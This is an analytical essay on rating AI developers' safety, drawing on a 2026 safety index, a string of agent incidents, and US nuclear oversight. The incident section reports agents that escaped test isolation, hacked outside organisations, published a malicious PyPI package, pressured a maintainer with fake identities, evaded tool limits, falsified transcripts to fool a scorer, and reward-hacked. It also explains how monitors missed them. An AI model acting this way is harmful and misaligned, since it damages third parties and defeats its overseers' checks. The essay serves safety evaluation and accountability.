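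The Chinese companies' C- grades also depend on what the panel looked at. Alibaba Cloud's model had the highest score on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, with 0.98 out of 1. During a training run, however, one of Alibaba's agents opened a hidden connection out of the company's network and diverted the company's processors to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity before its researchers did. Reviewers again gave credit for the response, judging that the company had dealt with the incident properly.

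Z.ai looks worse on some tests of agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a later rating, based only on test results, by the AI safety start-up Gray Swan. Z.ai's models were among the worst for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash also did badly, at 62.8%, although its Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in material it read. A performance grade for a whole company would have to average over differences this large. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has also chaired OpenAI's safety committee, and an OpenAI model had the lowest reward-hacking rate. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

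The regrouped grades are good evidence that one overall letter grade can hide a reversal, but they only weakly support the conclusion that Alibaba's systems are safer than Meta's.

### When the overall grade and its parts move in opposite directions

In the Winter 2025 edition, Meta had a D+ for Current Harms, the same as Alibaba Cloud and slightly better than Z.ai's D. Six months later, Meta had fallen to a D- and both Chinese companies had risen to a C-.

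Their overall scores moved in the opposite direction. In the winter, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 1.10 and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud 1.12 and 0.98. By the summer, Meta had risen to 1.32, while Z.ai had dropped to 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud to 0.87. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) accurately reported that Meta had climbed the ranking, but a parent worried about Meta's chatbots could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from this.

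The grades also don't show that Meta's products became more harmful over those six months. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two to the Current Harms domain, on incidents and military use. It also evaluated newer models and added Trager to the panel. Reviewers give one letter grade for the whole domain, so nobody can remove the two new indicators and recalculate the grades on the old basis. Current Harms, the only domain close to a performance rating, is therefore the hardest to compare over time.

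### Companies that don't answer

Five of the nine companies answered the survey for the Summer 2026 edition: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They are also the top five in the ranking, though Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also helps a company's grade, and the index can't separate these explanations.

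A company that doesn't answer the Index's survey can lose credit in two ways. Taking part is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, and the answers also fill gaps in the evidence for other domains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but Google DeepMind and Meta had other relevant material, some of which the reviewers got through the survey. Google DeepMind received a C- and Meta a D+ for Governance and Accountability, while the four companies that didn't answer received a D- or an F. Answering doesn't guarantee a better grade, since Z.ai answered and still got an F.

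xAI had answered before but did not this time, and its grade in this domain fell from a D to an F. Its governance may have deteriorated, or the reviewers may simply have had less to go on. Someone deciding whether to work there would want to know which.

The Future of Life Institute concedes most of this. It says that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It tries to choose indicators on which public evidence shows real differences between companies, and leaves out, for example, spending on the security of model weights, which companies rarely reveal. It also says that it can't verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. These are fair replies, but they appear in the methodology and not beside the grades, so readers can't tell from the table whether a company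 got an F for known bad practice or because it disclosed nothing.

### Reviewers who choose their own weights

The institute defends the reviewers' discretion by arguing that experts should be able to emphasise what they consider most critical. To keep their grading consistent, it defines each letter grade in absolute terms, so that reviewers don't simply rank the companies. It accepts that discretion and consistency are still in tension.

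The comments suggest that reviewers did apply different standards. When a company had no known whistleblowing policy and no known scandal, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. The institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have defence work. Anthropic's case had unusual features, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran, which the company has neither confirmed nor denied. Even so, an indicator that visibly affected the assessment of only one company out of nine is a weak basis for comparison.

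Readers cannot check how much these differences matter because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies. The institute could still publish the range of grades in each domain without naming reviewers, so that readers would know whether a C came from general agreement or from averaging an A with an F.

### Chinese companies and Chinese rules

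Companies in the United States often publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies base their practices more on laws, official standards and drafts that show what regulators will want next. The Future of Life Institute says this may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments. An index based on published frameworks will therefore give these companies low governance grades, whatever they do internally.

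To address this, the institute gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and lets them decide how much a legal duty should count. Somewhat oddly, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework but received a D- for Safety Frameworks, one step below xAI, which has one. DeepSeek also has none and received an F. The institute attributes the difference to the dedicated safety teams at Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

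Differences in regulation explain only part of the gap. China has binding national rules on privacy and on labelling AI-generated content, but the institute found none that explicitly address severe risks from frontier models or set out how to assess them. A Chinese company without a framework for those risks therefore can't argue that regulation makes one unnecessary.

The institute also writes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. If so, the index partly measures Chinese regulation. That may not matter to a user in Shanghai who wants AI-generated images labelled, but a foreign customer has more reason to ask whether the company would still label them where no law required it.

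## The 2026 AI agent incidents as a test of performance measurement

From July 2026, AI companies and outside investigators disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers or tried to. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anyone issuing a performance rating that autumn would have had to decide how these cases affected developers' grades.

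### The incidents

OpenAI's incident was the largest. In early July the company ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

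Anthropic then reviewed its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one case, a model called Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident in September.

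The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further cases up to late October. The table shows the main ones. Where a company named only the month of an incident, the last column gives the shortest possible delay.

| Developer | What its agents did | When | Disclosed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | 91 or more |
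| Anthropic | Broke into third parties' systems | January | 9 September | 221 or more |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | 18 September | 110 or more |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September | 98 |
| Perhaps OpenAI | Tried to break into Canada's national archives site | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | 123 |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 9 October | 83 |

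Meta also disclosed, on 5 August, that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project during one of AISI's own tests in July. The agent created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

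### Deciding what to count

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger kept by Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security. By 30 October the ledger held 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operator did not intend. This definition is hard to apply when it is unclear whether an action was harmful. OpenAI's agents also visited the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but they read public information and OpenAI found no sign of a compromise. Similarly, the false tip to Philadelphia police went into a spam folder and no detective saw it.

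Anthropic disclosed the tip along with other minor cases. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* sorts these cases into four kinds: running commands on outside servers through a software flaw, submitting forms on real websites, bypassing access controls to obtain data, and using link shorteners to evade a web tool's limits. A rater could defensibly count all of these or none, so Anthropic's total would depend more on the rater's definition of an incident than on what Claude did.

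A definition based on runaway agents also leaves out misuse. xAI's Grok produced sexualised images because users asked for them, so xAI's best-known failure of the year would not count.

Hopkins's remedy for rare disasters would favour counting failed attempts, along with escapes from test environments that harmed nobody. The agents that tried to get into the Canadian archives site seem to have failed, as did Mythos 5 in AISI's test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before the attack. A count of these escapes might have risen early enough to be useful. But OpenAI missed several of the signs, and a company can't report near misses it hasn't noticed.

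A rater who has settled the definition must still choose what to count. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, while OpenAI's single attack involved about 700 agents. Anthropic looks four times as bad as OpenAI if the rater counts incidents, but OpenAI looks about a hundred times as bad as Anthropic if the rater compares its agents with Anthropic's test runs. The agents on OpenAI's message board recruited and instructed one another, so counting them as 700 separate failures seems wrong, but so does giving them the same weight as a single agent.

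Press-based databases can also count one event twice. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, has a July entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and a September entry titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Both appear to describe the same three breaches.

### Severity

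Anthropic singled out different incidents in its two reports. In July it said the most serious impact came from its model Opus 4.7, which extracted a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5 and the PyPI package, because the model had gone to such lengths despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Both judgments are reasonable, since the first is about what happened to the victims and the second is about what the model might do next.

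If a rater scores only the harm done, the grade depends heavily on luck. AISI found no real-world harm from its incident, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance. With a less careful maintainer, a harmless case would have become a serious one even though the model was the same. Raters can avoid this problem by scoring the harm that would have followed if the last barrier had failed, but those scores are less reliable because raters will imagine different consequences.

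A developer's first account of a cause may also change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developer intends. It was also somewhat reassured that an internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. By September Anthropic had withdrawn the first judgment, and it now attributes the models' conduct to two kinds of misalignment: recklessness, and biased reasoning that favours whatever reading of the evidence lets the task continue. The research model's behaviour also became less reassuring. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, it kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so the original decision to stop may have been luck. A rater who had graded Anthropic in August would have had to revise both the category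 of failure and the evidence for the grade.

### Exposure

Anthropic's first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After learning of the fourth incident, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. The only new finding was another break-in, yet the rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, to seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million.

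Neither denominator works well for comparing companies. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model was not told to attack anything. A better measure of exposure would be the number of runs in which a model was told to hack and could reach the real internet. For the Hugging Face attack, METR gives the number of agents OpenAI launched only as tens of thousands. The attackers were 3.5% of the total if that number was 20,000 and 0.8% if it was 90,000.

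Most of the break-ins also happened during tests that companies run partly to find out how dangerous a model is. A developer that runs few such tests has little exposure and probably a clean record, so rating developers by a raw count of incidents rewards them for testing less. Dividing the count by exposure removes that reward, but the samples are very small.

### What 122 test runs can show

AISI's test has a much clearer denominator. AISI ran its cyber challenge 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is about 4.5% to 14.4%, so the true rate could plausibly be about half the observed rate or nearly double it. The 8.2% also pools results from all seven models, so it may not match the rate for the particular model a customer uses.

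AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in those 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These totals alone give no comparative rate, because Mythos 5 might have had many more runs and a single run can contain many actions. AISI also published the number of runs for each model. Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's came from one of its 35.

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval of about 11 to 35%.
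- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or 3%, with an interval of about 0.5 to 15%.

If the runs were independent, a gap this large would normally be fair evidence of a difference between the two models, since it would turn up only about 2% of the time if they had the same rate. These runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions arose mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. The nine bad runs may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, in which case the gap could easily be chance.

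The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for estimating how high a model's rate of misbehavior could still be after only clean runs. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* clean runs, a rate as high as 3/*n* is still compatible with the evidence at the usual 95% level.

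For the five models together, the limit is 3/44, or just under 7%. If the runs were split evenly, each model would have about nine, and the rule would give a limit of 33% for each (28% by exact calculation, because the rule is rough for so few runs). A model with nine clean runs could therefore have a higher true rate than the 21% observed for Mythos 5. The zeros are far too little evidence for a rater to give these models an A and Mythos 5 an F.

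Claiming a lower rate of misbehavior requires a much larger sample. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1% of runs takes about 300 runs without misbehavior. Ruling out a rate as low as 1 in 23,500, the rate in Anthropic's first review, would take about 70,000 such runs.

### How hard someone looked

The rule of three also assumes that the rater would notice any event that occurred. Anthropic used AI agents for its first search because there was a lot of material and little time, and the search missed a whole set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company found these transcripts in August while gathering records to share with METR, and they included the January break-in. The first search had therefore caught three of the four serious incidents now known, a detection rate of at most 75%.

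Victims are an unreliable backup for detecting incidents. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins.

A count of zero should therefore come with a description of the search behind it. METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. In a table of incident counts, though, METR's zero would look the same as one from a company that had searched all its transcripts, or from one that hadn't searched at all.

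### Late disclosure and the penalty for candour

Manifold found a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and public disclosure. The true median is probably longer, because the calculation excludes incidents that are still secret. A rater who stops collecting evidence on a given day will therefore miss many incidents from the preceding months. For example, before the Future of Life Institute's evidence cut-off on 3 June, Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems in January and April, and Google's had done so in May. None of these incidents was public by the cut-off, so even a perfectly designed performance grade would not have reflected them.

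The delay has two parts, which belong on different scales. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, notified its testing contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. For nearly all of the three months since April, Anthropic failed to notice the incidents, which is a performance failure. The week from discovery to publication reflects how the company handles bad news and belongs under governance. Google confirmed its three break-ins only after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare incident.

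Anthropic says that the wish to disclose quickly limited both its first search and its first analysis. METR wants investigations to establish which models took part, which safeguards were running and what in training caused the behaviour, and The Decoder reports that METR expects this to take weeks or months. METR suggests narrower early investigations to publish the basic facts. Raters could similarly start with a provisional grade. At present they would often struggle to give even that, since only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's ledger name the exact model and version, and 24% fully disclose the root cause.

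Companies that search hard and publish what they find also end up with longer records. Anthropic has three entries in the Associated Press's timeline and Google has one. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, but some surely exists because Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and then published a police tip that nobody had read. METR faced the same tension as an investigator. It admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

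A rater can credit a company for disclosing an incident on the governance scale and still count the incident itself on the performance scale. This is cleaner than marking self-reported incidents more leniently, which would stop the performance grade from measuring performance, and it is one of the better practical arguments for having two scales. A headline about the lower performance grade would still hurt the company. Refusing to give a performance grade to any company that hasn't searched its records would probably help more, since a company that stayed silent would then get no grade instead of a good one. A legal duty to report would probably help more too.

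### When a contractor ran the test

A start-up called Irregular built or ran the tests behind all four of Anthropic's incidents and those at Meta and Google. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A rater who lowers the grades of all three developers may therefore be counting one firm's mistakes several times, and the incidents are weaker evidence of how the developers differ than the same number of unrelated incidents would be. OpenAI's case was different because its agents broke through isolation that the company itself had set up.

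Anthropic says that it and Irregular misunderstood each other, and that either could have caught the problem by checking the connections or watching the logs. It is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A rating should probably also treat the developer as solely responsible, because the developer chose the contractor and supplied the model. A rule that excused contracted work would let companies improve their records by outsourcing their riskiest tests.

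That reasoning doesn't apply to AISI's test. AISI allowed internet access, had the developers' filters turned off and misconfigured some of the tasks. Anthropic controlled none of this, but Mythos 5's conduct in the test is still evidence about the model. Similar cases will probably recur. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff during an evaluation by a third party, Trajectory Labs. One workable rule is to hold whoever was responsible for the test accountable for the containment failure, and the developer accountable for how the model behaved once it got out.

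### Standard tests instead of incidents

A rater who runs standard tests avoids many of these problems. The rater can choose the denominator, give each model the same number of runs, and publish results without waiting for developers to disclose incidents. The benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's index mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests, but tests can also cover long tasks with tools. Anthropic built several such tests after its incidents, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

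The only direct evidence on whether such tests predict anything is discouraging. Anthropic audited its models before releasing them, and it says the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The new tests, written after the incidents, fill that gap, but Anthropic expects that others remain.

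A rater can test a model alone or with the filters and monitors used in deployment, and the results can differ greatly. Anthropic found that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the filters in a coding product would have blocked two of the three. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* makes a similar claim about OpenAI's production guardrails. Both companies were assessing their own safeguards, after they knew what to look for.

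One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, did worse. It would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Safeguards that rely on a model's own account can therefore fail when the model does.

A hospital buying a chatbot wants the result measured with safeguards on. For a company in Hugging Face's position, the result with safeguards off is more relevant, because developers run powerful models that way internally. A rating should include both results separately, because averaging them would hide as much as averaging governance and performance scores.

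The drop from 80% to 30% between Mythos 5 and its successors is larger than most differences anyone could hope to measure between companies, so a company's grade would be out of date within months unless the rater repeated the tests at every release. Some of the models in the incidents were never released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal-only research model, and Anthropic's cases include an internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't test these models, so a rating that covers only public products would miss the systems that caused much of the damage.

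The tests also change. In February 2025 Anthropic's cyber evaluations used a set of 40 challenges, and by 2026 it had added benchmarks that ask models to find previously unknown flaws. Measuring a trend requires at least one test that stays the same. Anthropic has tried something like this for biased reasoning. It compared its production models from the Claude 4 series of 2025 onwards and found that biased reasoning has generally declined. The two newest models had the lowest rates on a test that Anthropic had held out from training.

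Mythos 5 misbehaved at different rates in different set-ups. The rate was 21% of runs in AISI's test and roughly 80% in Anthropic's exercise. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a third figure from reviews that AISI and Anthropic published in October. When restarted from a particular point in the transcript of the GitHub incident, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

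Small details can change these rates a lot. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often. Impossible tasks seem to make misbehaviour more common. Many of the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had accidentally been given an impossible task, and some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so flawed tasks don't fully explain it.

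The order of the models varies less across the three tests than the percentages do, and Mythos 5 is worst in all three. This is some support for ranking models instead of publishing a single failure rate, but the support is weakened because two of the tests recreate situations in which Mythos 5 had already failed. Recreating an incident that involved another company's model might well produce a different order.

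A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make its grade too generous. The 2026 incidents suggest that a model may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems, and treating the world as a test made its behaviour worse. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. If they would stop on the real internet, a 30% failure rate is too harsh, but if they would mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, the rate is about right. Anthropic is cautious about how far its results carry over to the real world.

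Researchers can partly test whether a model's stated belief explains its actions by changing the evidence the model sees and checking whether its actions change. For the PyPI incident, Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and Mythos 5 acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the GitHub case, even plain statements often failed to stop the model, which continued after AISI told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. These experiments suggest that Mythos 5's stated belief in a simulation explains less of its behaviour than Anthropic first thought. They also require transcripts and access that an outside rater working from a public product would not have.

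Agents may also tamper with the evidence. OpenAI's agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and some worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small-scale falsification of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A rater who grades agents from their transcripts needs a second set of logs that the agents cannot access.

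## US nuclear plants: from management grades to safety indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's commercial reactors. For about two decades, NRC managers used their overall judgment to grade how well each plant was run. In April 2000 the NRC replaced those grades with a system based on measured indicators and inspection findings, which does not grade management separately. The change is in effect a long experiment in dropping something like a governance rating and relying on a performance rating alone.

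### Grades set by senior managers

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to a recommendation that every operator should face regular, open review. The NRC responded with the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. Every 12 to 24 months, NRC staff rated each plant in several "functional areas" as Category 1 (superior), 2 or 3 (acceptable). A rating in any of the three categories meant that the plant complied with the rules.

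In 1993, the NRC cut SALP's functional areas from seven to four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support (NRC, *Implementing the Revised Systematic Assessment of Licencee Performance (SALP) Program*, 1993). The change removed the separate grade for "safety assessment/quality verification", which was probably the closest thing SALP had to a governance rating. Raters would instead consider this subject within each of the four areas. A few operators later said it wasn't getting enough attention.

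The new plant support grade covered radiation controls, emergency preparedness, security, chemistry and fire protection. Several operators called it meaningless because it combined unrelated areas.

A board of four senior NRC managers, usually including three from the plant's own region, set the grades. *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (Taylor, 1996) reports that the NRC issued 44 assessments in fiscal 1995. Seven sites earned a 1 in every area, so the NRC inspected them less and waited longer before their next assessment. Six sites received a 3 in at least one area, and the NRC planned more inspection of those areas.

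A second process ran alongside SALP. After a serious loss of cooling water at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, senior managers began meeting to decide which plants belonged on a "Watch List". Regional administrators could override the decision, sometimes against the plant's own data. According to the NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), a listed plant usually shut down for a year or two to fix its problems, at a cost of perhaps $250 million to $500 million.

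With that much money at stake, operators wanted to predict their grades but often couldn't. They told the NRC that the categories were based on opinion instead of consistent criteria, and that investors and state officials saw a 3 as a failing grade. Only operators and their trade association made these complaints, since no member of the public answered the NRC's request for comments. But in its own history, the NRC accepts much of the criticism. Its regions judged similar problems differently, and the decisions were hard to repeat and didn't take enough account of risk.

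### From cornerstones to colours

In 1998 NRC staff proposed scoring every inspection finding and adding up the points. The commissioners disliked the scoring and objected to colour-coded categories. The industry had meanwhile proposed a few objective indicators with fixed thresholds. The Reactor Oversight Process drew on both proposals and kept the colour coding. The NRC introduced it at all plants on 2 April 2000, after a six-month trial at eight sites.

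The process starts from seven "cornerstones", the things that must go right for a plant to be safe. Three follow the course of an accident. "Initiating events" covers upsets such as a sudden shutdown, "mitigating systems" covers the equipment that should bring an upset under control, and "barrier integrity" covers the metal and concrete that keep radioactive material in if that equipment fails. The other four are emergency preparedness, public radiation safety, occupational radiation safety, and security.

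Evidence on each cornerstone comes from performance indicators and inspections. Operators report the indicators, of which there were 17 by 2014, every quarter. Inspectors check those figures and examine whatever the indicators don't cover.

The NRC then rates each indicator and inspection finding Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious. For reactor safety, the common measure is core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that damages the fuel. To set the indicator thresholds, staff worsened the relevant input in mathematical models of plant risk until this frequency rose by 1 in 100,000 per year (the line between White and Yellow) or 1 in 10,000 per year (between Yellow and Red).

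For a finding about broken equipment, the result also depends on how long the equipment was out of action. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a backup generator raises core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year for as long as the generator is unavailable. If it is unavailable for 30 days, the increase averaged over the year is

(30 ÷ 365) × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000008

This is just under 1 in 100,000, so the finding is White. After 60 days the figure doubles and the finding is Yellow. This can happen even if nothing goes wrong during those days, because the NRC treats the failure as a sign of an underlying problem that would recur if the operator didn't fix it. Some findings, such as those on security, don't fit this calculation, so the NRC sets their thresholds according to how strongly it thinks it should respond.

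Finally, the Action Matrix determines how the NRC responds to the colours. The table gives the main rules as they stood until 2026, based on *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) and the NRC's basis document.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Everything Green | Routine inspection |
| 2. Regulatory response | One or two Whites in a performance area | Extra inspection, including whether the operator considered weaknesses in its safety culture |
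| 3. Degraded performance | Three Whites or one Yellow in a performance area | Wider inspection, with the NRC's own finding on whether safety culture contributed |
| 4. Multiple/repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several Yellows or one Red, or long-running problems | Extensive inspection, including a review of an outside assessment of safety culture |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | Unacceptable performance overall | Shutdown |

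The column is a composite grade but not an average, so no number of Greens can cancel out a Red. Managers can depart from the prescribed response only with written reasons and approval from the NRC's top staff official. The NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* records no departures that year.

In 2005, the NRC took security out of the Action Matrix and began assessing it separately, to keep sensitive details secret after the September 2001 attacks. Staff came to think that the split could constrain the NRC's response and prevent it from seeing a plant's performance as a whole, and in July 2012 the NRC returned security to the matrix. This is evidence against basing enforcement on two unconnected scales, but not against publishing two grades that the same inspectors read together.

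### One finding and its consequence

In *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that sat on the panel evaluating the 1999 trial, traces one finding in detail. An emergency diesel generator at the Robinson plant in South Carolina failed in 2010 and again months later. Workers eventually found that a small pin left over from assembly could rotate and jam an electrical switch. They had operated the switch many times during the first repair, and the pin had never jammed it.

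The NRC issued a White finding because it judged that maintenance workers should have found the cause after the first failure. A single White finding takes a reactor out of column 1 and leads to an extra inspection of how the operator diagnosed and fixed the problem. At that time, a finding counted for at least four quarters, even if the operator fixed the fault at once. The commissioners dropped that minimum in 2023, so a finding now closes when the operator passes the extra inspection.

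UCS argues that the fault was too subtle for anyone to have caught the first time, and that at another plant it would have been rated no worse than Green. It suspects that the NRC gave Robinson a worse rating because the plant had already had several problems that year. The technical argument is fairly convincing, but UCS is guessing about the motive. If UCS is right, the NRC was again grading management, but within the risk grade, where readers couldn't see it.

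UCS also reports, citing unnamed NRC insiders, that managers once changed a preliminary Yellow rating to Green because they had no inspectors to spare for the follow-up. Outsiders can't check that story. There is, however, plenty of time to argue over serious findings. Of 17 potentially serious findings since 2018 that the NRC reviewed, 11 took longer than its 255-day target.

At Palo Verde in Arizona, the matrix worked as its designers intended. The operator dismissed the first poor results as isolated events, but extra inspections found more. The reactors moved through columns 2, 3 and 4 until the company replaced the plant's senior managers. UCS credits the new managers with improving performance instead of defending it.

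### Management without a grade

The designers of the new process knew that management mattered, and they identified three "cross-cutting" areas that affect every cornerstone: human performance, how well the operator finds and fixes its own problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. These areas are close to what a governance rating would cover, at least in the part that concerns practice rather than formal structure.

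They decided against grading these areas because they assumed that a poor safety culture would eventually produce bad indicators or inspection findings, making a separate assessment redundant. Fairness was another reason. The commissioners wanted staff to show a clear link to significant findings or worsening indicators before acting on broad concerns about how an operator ran its plant.

The cross-cutting areas remain as labels for inspection findings. Inspectors can mark a finding with a contributing cause, and under the rules in force before 2026 they chose from a list of 23. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* defines a "theme" as six findings with the same label within a year, 20 findings anywhere in human performance, or 12 in problem-solving. A theme in three consecutive assessments becomes a "cross-cutting issue", which the NRC raises formally with the operator. Themes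 and cross-cutting issues have no colour and don't move a plant to another column.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found a hole the size of a football in the reactor vessel head, the steel lid over the fuel. Water had been leaking through cracked nozzles and corroding the metal. The NRC estimated that no US reactor had come closer to a meltdown since Three Mile Island. The plant stayed shut for two years, and its owner admitted putting production ahead of safety.

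The indicators gave no warning of the hole at Davis-Besse. Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, notes that all of the plant's ratings were Green in the quarter when workers found it. The NRC held its annual public meeting near the plant in April 2002, and its assessment for the previous year ranked Davis-Besse among the best performers in the country.

The Davis-Besse case is strong evidence against the assumption that poor management will show up in the indicators in time, but weaker evidence that a governance grade would have done better. In March 2001 NRC inspectors examined how the plant found and fixed its own problems, and concluded that it did so properly. After the discovery, the NRC judged the same arrangements so inadequate that it wouldn't let the reactor restart until the company had corrected them. A governance grade in 2001 would presumably have relied on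 the March inspection and been favorable.

Both kinds of evidence failed partly because Davis-Besse received too little inspection. The NRC's task force found that the regional office regarded the plant as a good performer and sent its inspectors to plants with known problems. Inspector posts at Davis-Besse stood empty for long periods. In 1999 the plant received significantly fewer inspection hours than comparable plants in the region, so the shortfall began under the old system. UCS describes a loop in which the plant's good reputation led to less inspection, which produced few findings, which in turn protected the reputation.

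In 2004 the commissioners told staff to address safety culture more fully, and staff introduced a revised process in June 2006. It gave inspectors clearer rules for raising cross-cutting issues and added safety culture checks to the extra inspections in columns 2, 3 and 4, but safety culture still got no colour rating. Davis-Besse had been in column 1, where those extra inspections don't happen, so much of the reform would not have applied to it.

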